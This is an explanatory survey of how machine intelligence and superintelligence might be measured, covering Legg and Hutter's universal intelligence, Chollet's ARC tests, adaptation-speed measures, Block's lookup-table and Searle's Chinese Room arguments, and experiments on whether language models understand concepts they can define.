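In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to turn these ideas into a test that both people and machines could take. They couldn't just draw environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights, because the simplest environment would come up about half the time and many others would be uninformative, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. They instead designed a new family of environments in which an agent's actions always affect its rewards and random behaviour gets an average reward of zero.

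The result was Lambda One, a set of seven exercises that take a person about 20 minutes. Each exercise has between three and nine linked cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move between linked cells, each repeating a fixed pattern. The test-taker also moves once per turn, and gains a reward for landing on Good's cell or a penalty for landing on Evil's. Nobody tells the test-taker which character is which. A computer generates the layout and the pattern of moves at random. Larger exercises have longer patterns and allow more turns, from 20 to 80.

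Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the test to 20 students and staff from a university department. They gave the same exercises to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

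With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had also picked the program's two main settings from 400 combinations to suit this kind of exercise. Still, people are so much more intelligent than Q-learning by any ordinary standard that a good test should have shown a large gap. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also said that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and that the scores did not reflect the real difference.

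They thought the main fault was the choice of environments. Most of the exercises had very simple patterns, and Good and Evil did not react to the test-taker, so social skill was useless. Each exercise also started afresh, which gave people little chance to build on what they had learned. The measure of complexity worked to some extent, as both the people and the program tended to score lower on exercises with more complex patterns.

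Legg and Hutter had foreseen a result like this. They wrote that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning programs. Someone who fully accepted their definition could therefore say that Lambda One's result was correct and that our ordinary judgement is biased towards our own species. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues instead trusted the ordinary judgement and blamed the test. Most people would agree with them, but this meant using humans to check a measure that was supposed to be independent of humans.

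### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different measure. He argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. He gave the example of a program that plays a video game by finding the most similar situation in an enormous table and copying the action listed there. With a large enough table, it could beat any human at that game, but it would be useless in a different one.

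Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, since nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays well must have learned it. The same inference fails for a chess program. Chollet holds that the intelligence belongs to the engineers who wrote the program, and that the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. His formal version separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. The system practises a task, gets feedback and produces a program for doing the task. The program then faces new situations without any further help from the system. Leaving out some details, the score on one task is

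value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the task matters to whoever is doing the measuring. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations differ from the ones in practice. It is zero if the simplest rule that worked in practice also works in the test.

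Suppose two programs learn to play the same card game equally well. The game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both programs start with priors of 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.5 and the second needs 4.5, the first scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The second program's developers can't close the gap by building in the knowledge it now has to learn, because that would only move the same amount from experience to priors.

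In theory, Chollet's measure has a scale with a zero, which IQ lacks, so it could show that one system is five times as efficient as another. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, though, because Chollet measures knowledge and experience with the same theory of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter used. His definition also assumes a fixed reference machine.

### Whether the tasks must be human ones

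Chollet rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He writes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." His argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no system can be good at everything, so any measure has to be tied to some range of tasks.

He then argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route that visits every dot on a page, a problem that resembles navigation. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, but they do less well in three and cannot do it in four.

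He thinks the general factor doesn't count against this, because a statistician could extract a similar factor of physical fitness from sports. People who sprint well also tend to be better than average at swimming, sit-ups and marathons, but that doesn't mean a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

This is a good argument that a measure needs a range of tasks, but it doesn't show that they have to be human tasks. Chollet defends using human tasks on the more practical ground that they are the only ones we can sensibly assess for now. He adds that people hardly recognise intelligence in anything too unlike themselves, and would not recognise it at all in a system whose abilities didn't overlap with theirs. Both points concern what people can recognise and test, which might change as testing tools improve.

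His view does not rule out superintelligence either. He sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit, and accepts that a machine could learn human tasks more efficiently than people do or cover a wider range of tasks. He says such a system would have intelligence beyond that of humans.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet put his idea into practice by designing a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on earlier ones should be of limited help. To make the comparison with people fair, the puzzles rely only on knowledge that humans seem to have from birth or soon after, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist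 and that some things pursue goals. They don't use words or learned symbols.

The puzzles now form the first of three tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The second, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for machines. The foundation tried its puzzles on about 400 people, who on average solved around 60% of them, and kept only those that at least two people had solved. In 2025 the best entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system scored 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, got this score on a hidden set of puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The best systems therefore score well above the average person on a test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

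ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. A score of 100% means finishing every game about as efficiently as people do.

Scores on this test vary greatly with the software around the model, called a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for that model with the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model keep notes as it plays, at a cost of $26,000. The model scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's own systems, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a harness that was also adapted to those systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger agent system.

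OpenAI had already run into this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous open problem in mathematics but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two changes that helped. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed the record of a long game. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one. But if engineers designed a harness specifically for these games, Chollet would count their knowledge among the system's priors, and the score alone doesn't show whether they did.

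Language models also start with much more knowledge than such a test assumes, surely so if they were trained on much of the internet. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use the test on systems like that. A model's score shows that it can solve new puzzles, which many people once doubted, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person who solves as many.

The foundation tries to capture efficiency by recording what each system costs to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar scores differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. However, cost reflects the price of computing, whereas Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience.

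*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle and not intelligence in general. GPT-5.6 Sol lends this some support, since it would be odd to call a system unintelligent for being bad at small video games when it could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Chollet could answer that its mathematical skill came from an enormous amount of training. That may well be true, but someone who wants to know what the machine can do will care more about the proof than about how much training it took.

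### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill, but they object to using humans as the standard. They point out that some systems surpass people by playing against themselves or exploring simulations, without imitating anyone, and they fear that human-level tests would confine AI to human tasks. They propose replacing AGI with a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which a system would reach if it could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

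They also reject universal intelligence, arguing that a system with finite resources can't be good at infinitely many tasks. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula shrink so fast that a finite number of environments determines almost the whole score. The objection would be decisive if all tasks counted equally.

Speed has a unit, so it can express how far ahead of people a machine is. However, the result depends on what one counts. Suppose a person learns to play a new board game well in 20 games over 48 hours, and a program reaches the same level by playing a million games against itself in an hour. The program is 48 times as fast by the clock, so it is ahead by the measure of Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to minimise the time a system takes to adapt. But it needed 50,000 times as many games, so the person is far more efficient by Chollet's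 standard.

Measuring learning by elapsed time favours machines wherever practice is quick and takes few resources. It favours them less in a field such as farming, where a program that learns only from real harvests has to wait as long as everyone else. Prior knowledge also affects the result, because a system that has practised something similar will learn a new task sooner.

Including tasks that humans can't do is an advance, and testers can sometimes check the results even when no human can do the task. Goldfeder and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Nobody could make such predictions unaided with any accuracy, but researchers can check them against shapes measured in a laboratory.

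It is hard to decide which of these tasks should count. Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks to have "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They leave the definition of utility to others, but mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. Under either definition, people would still choose the tasks, though they would no longer set the standard of performance.

### Scores above the human level

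The three measures can give different results for the same superhuman machine. A machine that learned exactly as much from each example as a person does but thought 100 times as fast would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure would score it no higher than the person, because in their framework the environment waits for the agent to act. They deliberately left computing resources out of their definition, and remarked that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The machine's score on Chollet's measure would also equal the person's, since it needs as much experience. Only Goldfeder and colleagues' measure would score it higher, by a factor of up to 100.

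A machine that thinks at human speed but needs only a tenth as many examples would do well on Chollet's measure. It would also be faster than people at any task where examples are slow to collect. Its universal intelligence would probably be higher than a person's, but perhaps only slightly.

The formula gives very little weight to complex environments. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one environment for each value of K, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that is perfect in the 20 simplest environments and fails in all the others scores 0.999999 out of a maximum of 1. If the tasks that only a superintelligence could manage all lie beyond the first 20, mastering every one of them adds about one millionth to its score. The real formula has many environments of similar complexity, so the numbers would be different, but the pattern is the same on any reference machine. For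 much the same reason, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that an agent that solves everything up to 20 bits and nothing beyond is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

In theory, universal intelligence can rank agents far above the human level, but the difference between two agents' scores is a poor guide to how much more one can do than the other. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a large sample of environments. A sample drawn according to the measure's weights would contain few of the difficult environments that would separate a superintelligence from a very good human.

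Chollet's measure has no such limit in theory, but the tests built on it do. Two systems that both score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 may have very different abilities, just as two machines could both get the top score on an IQ test. Designers could make harder puzzles, including some that no person can solve. For example, they could have a computer generate a grid by applying a 50-step rule, and they would have the right answer even if nobody could work out the rule.

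It would still be unclear what a high score on such puzzles meant. Psychologists trust IQ tests partly because the scores predict how people do at school and at work. To check a test for superhuman machines in the same way, researchers would need a range of such machines and would have to see whether those with higher scores also did better at other things, such as science or engineering.

A machine might know a vast amount and outperform the best experts in nearly every field, yet learn new things slowly. Chollet would give it a low score, and so would Goldfeder and colleagues. It would still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and could be one by Genewein and colleagues', because both definitions concern what a system can do, not how efficiently it learned to do it.

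## Thought experiments on performance without understanding

The definitions of superintelligence and most of the formal measures concern only what a machine achieves. Some philosophers argue that this leaves out something essential, because a machine could do well at any range of tasks without understanding any of them. Understanding here means grasping why something is true in a way that carries over to new cases. If these philosophers are right, a machine could outperform everyone at everything and still not be intelligent in the sense that people are.

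Their arguments rest on thought experiments, imagined cases that test what a concept covers.

### Turing's concession

Turing (1950) thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

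Turing then raised an objection to his own imitation game. A machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but that differs greatly from what people do. Such a machine could lose the game by being unlike a person, just as a person who tried to pass for a machine would lose by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong, but he answered that we need not worry about it if a machine plays the game well.

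Turing's imitation game is a poor test of superhuman intelligence, because a superintelligent machine would have to hide most of its abilities to win. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

Turing also believed that questioning could reveal understanding. Examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written a sonnet why it chose "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

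This works on students because nobody can memorise an answer to every possible follow-up question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that had.

### Block's machine

Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. A large team with unlimited time could in principle go through them all.

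In one version of the machine, the programmers write down a sensible reply to every remark that could open a conversation. They then write a reply to everything the interrogator could type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as one particular person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The finished machine finds the stored branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line.

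The programmers have covered everything the interrogator could type, so the machine replies as sensibly as Aunt Bertha in every possible conversation of that length. Block still concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Block compared his machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

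The machine also cannot apply what it has stored to new cases. Its answer to "What is 12 plus 7?" does not help it answer "What is 12 plus 8?", which needs its own entry. If someone deleted that entry, the machine could not work out the answer the way a child who can add would.

Block claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking it up, doesn't count as intelligence. He accepted that an intelligent machine might work differently from people. He imagined friendly Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He also thought that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to them, just as a child's intelligence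 is its own whatever the parents contributed.

Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, as distinct from the comparative sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. IQ tests measure intelligence in the comparative sense, and the people who use them assume that every test-taker can think. So the machine might score higher than most people without being able to think.

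Formal measures of intelligence give different scores to a machine that looks up its replies in a table. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence depends only on an agent's actions, so the machine gets the same score as a person who would act identically. Chollet's measure would count the whole table as prior knowledge and give the machine a score near zero.

Block argued that the same method would work for every kind of behaviour. A robot's camera could produce pictures made of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a finite number, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of pictures the robot might receive in a lifetime and store a suitable movement for each. A wider range of tasks would only require a bigger table.

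### The size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges, and the interrogator can type any of 10¹⁰ (ten billion) remarks in each. The programmers need 10¹⁰ replies for the first exchange. The interrogator can follow each of those with any of 10¹⁰ new remarks, so the programmers need 10²⁰ replies for the second exchange and 10²⁰⁰ for the twentieth. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per reply, the table would use them all up on the eighth exchange.

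Other estimates are larger. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000.

Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. Likewise, one logically possible machine that replies sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute this definition.

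This answer succeeds against the definition, but Block's further suggestion that a version of the machine might be physically possible is much less convincing. One of his ideas was to restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, 20 exchanges would need 10⁶⁰ replies, and Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block conceded that such restrictions only delay the point at which the machine becomes too large.

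Another response is to revise the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining it as the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a similar measure, which scores a table by dividing the base-2 logarithm of its number of entries by the total bits stored. A table with 1,024 entries of ten bits each scores 10 / 10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables score lower.

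Block welcomed this sort of repair as a concession, because anyone who adds a condition about storage or search accepts the claim he had set out to prove, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine.

The size of the table still matters for judging real machines. A table large enough to cover any hour-long conversation would not fit in the universe, so a program that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever its questioners choose must produce at least some of its replies in some way other than looking up whole conversations.

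### A table of superhuman answers

Block's argument might seem to apply only to machines that match people. His example imitates an ordinary person, Aunt Bertha, and a table that people fill in can't contain an answer that none of them knows.

The limit is higher than it looks because the programmers can take as long as they like. Suppose 100,000 experts spend a century on each reply, doing all the thinking before anyone asks the machine a question. The machine can then give in a second an answer that no individual could have reached in a lifetime. It would outperform any one person at every task in the table, which is all that some definitions of superintelligence require. It would probably also outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, the standard in Genewein and colleagues' definition.

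The table could contain only answers that the people who filled it in could work out. It therefore could not be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, if that means a system that finds answers people would never find, however long they worked.

But people don't have to fill in the table. Block remarks in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. We can likewise imagine an accident that produces a table with a correct answer to every scientific question, including those no human could answer. So superhuman performance without understanding is also logically possible.

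For some tasks, a table of answers could be built without relying on accident. A computer can check a fully formal mathematical proof, so another computer could generate every possible text of 1,000 characters and keep those that pass. The resulting table would include proofs that nobody had thought of. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts to try, so this is no more practical than the original machine.

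A superintelligent machine could also write superhuman answers for the table. The table would then relay the machine's answers, as Jones relays the grandmasters' moves.

Block's logical point therefore applies to superintelligence too, but the practical case against a lookup table is stronger there. Nobody can store in advance the answer to a question that nobody has answered. A machine that regularly answers such questions must have some way to find the answers, which might be a vast search, a collection of shortcuts or a grasp of why the answers are right. The same possibilities arise in the dispute over proofs that AI systems have produced.

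### The Chinese Room

Block ruled out one way of producing intelligent behaviour. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, tried to rule out every computer program at once.

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

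Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he looks up their shapes in the rule book to find which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions about a story, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program.

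A distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr helps to separate Searle's argument from Block's. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, Marr held that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Block's machine solves the same problem as Aunt Bertha by a different procedure. Searle argued that even the right procedure isn't enough, because understanding depends on the causal powers of the material, as digestion does.

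Searle allowed that things other than brains might have the causal powers that produce understanding. He wrote that we are machines ourselves, and we think. Martians might understand with brains made of other stuff, and so might an artificial machine that duplicated the relevant powers of a brain. His argument leaves room for a superintelligence that understands, provided its understanding doesn't come from its program alone.

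**The systems reply.** Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system does, including the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The man is only a part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

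That answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, but critics deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Block and the philosopher David Cole both thought the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole pointed out that someone could ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his own memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them does little to show that no one does.

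Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply assert, without argument, that the system understands. His complaint is fair, since the dispute is about whether good answers are evidence of understanding. But he hasn't shown that the system doesn't understand. A person can understand English even though no single neuron does, so a system may understand a language that none of its parts understands.

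**The robot reply.** Other critics agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it has no contact with the outside world. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. These critics argue that if the computer were in a robot with cameras and arms, it could learn to connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers.

Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man more symbols. The man would follow more rules without knowing that some symbols came from cameras or that others moved the robot's arms. Searle also noted that the robot reply contradicts the claim he was attacking, because it makes understanding depend on more than the program.

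The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that the program was not enough for understanding, but thought he was wrong about the robot. A man shuffling papers inside the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, but that doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was.

### What an imagined case can establish

Searle's conclusion depends on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and people may have poor intuitions about such a strange system. If the rule book were a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, producing one word would take roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic, or more than 6,000 years for a man doing one step a second.

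The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point about light. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and waving a magnet about in a dark room produces such waves. The room stays dark because their frequency is far too low for the eye to detect. A person who trusted their eyes would wrongly conclude that light can't be made of electromagnetic waves.

Block's case needs a weaker intuition, since looking up a stored reply is about as simple as a process can be. It shows that performing well and understanding are different concepts, because we can describe a machine that performs well without understanding. The possibility of a perfect forgery similarly shows that looking like a banknote is different from being one, but not whether a particular note is forged or how many forgeries are in circulation. Block's case likewise doesn't show whether any actual machine performs well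 without understanding, or how common such machines are.

Finding out how a particular machine works requires examining it, not just reflecting on an imaginary lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets aside what Searle and Block argued about lookup tables and asks whether language models work like such tables at all. It concludes that this is highly implausible in the cases it considers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues, from research on the models' internal workings, that they are not just real-world versions of Block's machine.

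### What might be missing

Critics who say that a machine performs well without understanding may mean that it lacks the right internal process, a connection between its symbols and the world, or conscious comprehension. A machine could have any one of these without the others, and success on a wider range of tasks would provide different evidence about each.

Block's machine lacks the right internal process. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what that process was, beyond a "richness" that might involve general principles for learning and solving problems. Success on a range of tasks never guarantees such a process, because in principle a bigger table could cover them all. In practice, success on a wider range is good evidence of one, since each new kind of task makes memorised answers less feasible. The evidence is best when the tasks are unlike any the machine has handled before,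 because then it needs something that carries over from earlier tasks. The evidence can still mislead, because there are many possibilities between a pure table and a full grasp of the subject. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist with a few keyword tricks, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

The robot reply is an attempt to connect symbols to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued that a system's symbols need grounding, meaning a link through senses and movement to the things they stand for. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a survey in Spanish, describes the linguist Emily Bender's example of someone who knows no Thai and is locked in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, this person might learn the patterns well enough to produce suitable replies, but Bender argues that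 the person would never understand the language.

More tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the person in the library could answer a million more questions in Thai and still have only text to learn from. A different kind of task could help, such as fetching a red cup from an unfamiliar kitchen. A machine that does this reliably must have some link between the words and the cup. Fodor and Searle disagreed about whether such a link is enough for meaning. A system trained only on text arguably has an indirect link already, since many of the people who wrote about hamburgers had eaten them.

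Searle increasingly used "understanding" to mean conscious comprehension, the experience of grasping what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in 2010 he said his argument was about consciousness, although the original version doesn't directly support that. If a machine can do everything a conscious being does without being conscious, no range of tasks could give it conscious comprehension or reveal that it had none. Success at a task would be evidence of conscious comprehension only if the task required it, and nobody has shown that any task does.

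Turing thought that anyone who consistently refused to accept behaviour as evidence of thought would have to doubt that other people think, since we judge them by their behaviour too. Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but it leaves us with no way to test whether a machine understands in his sense.

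Searle applied the argument to superintelligence in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, quotes his view that superintelligent computers would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation". It also quotes Bostrom's statement that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. A computer that far outperformed every human without being conscious would therefore be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but have no intelligence in Searle's.

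## Experiments on whether high scores go with understanding

Nobody knows how to detect conscious comprehension in a machine, but researchers can test whether its grasp of an idea carries over to new cases. They usually find a question that a model answers correctly, then give it a different task that anyone who understood the answer could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of consistent ways. For example, a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has 8 will define a haiku wrongly, write faulty haikus and misjudge other people's, so a single question about the definition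 is enough to expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat grasping a concept as having the right rule for sorting every relevant piece of text into correct and incorrect. A "keystone set" is a small set of questions that no person with a mistaken rule would answer entirely correctly, so anyone who gets them all right must have the right rule. The same questions are a valid test of machines only if machines misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. (Psychologists have a related requirement, called measurement invariance, that a test relate scores to ability in the same way in both groups it compares.) But a machine might define a haiku perfectly and still write lines of the wrong length. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

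To find out how common it is, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, then judged whether examples fitted it, wrote new examples under certain constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit.

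GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. It then failed to produce rhyming words for a poem in that scheme and, when the researchers asked, acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme.

Overall, the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they got about 28% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. The paper reports this rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

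Results varied widely around these averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct a game. Some of the game theory tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. For example, one involved filling in a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing). Another constraint was impossible to meet as worded, because it required a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, even across players, and in a symmetric game both players get the same payoff whenever they make the same choice.

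The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, in which models wrote follow-up questions to exam questions, answered them and marked the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's marks differed from the expected marks, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

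The experiment had no human comparison group. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The critic also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That is fair for judging examples, but the critic wrongly halves the writing and editing rates too, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Even so, the critic guesses that people would do better than the models and accepts the result as some evidence that models generalise badly.

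Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about memorised definitions. They tried also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, but models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. They also print mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Neither the stricter test nor the mistakes show how often people who can define a Nash equilibrium fail to construct one. Such comparisons with people are often missing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce benchmarks, counted 146 that compared models with people and 305 that didn't.

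All seven models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. The closest thing is an informal test of somewhat later models in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026), which asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web app for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code, but often included impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn although Black was already in check. That program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable, but would check that the app did its job. Mineault and colleagues warn that newer models may have no trouble with this task, so the test is stronger evidence that machines can fail in ways humans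 don't than that they still fail in this particular way.

### Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can predict orbits too, but it also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler could has also learned what Newton knew.

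Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 when predictions match the truth exactly and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

They then gave the model a little extra training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should need very few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. Next they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a computer search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five different samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves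 out distance, though under Newton's law doubling a planet's distance from its sun cuts the force to a quarter.

The task was feasible, since a much simpler method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

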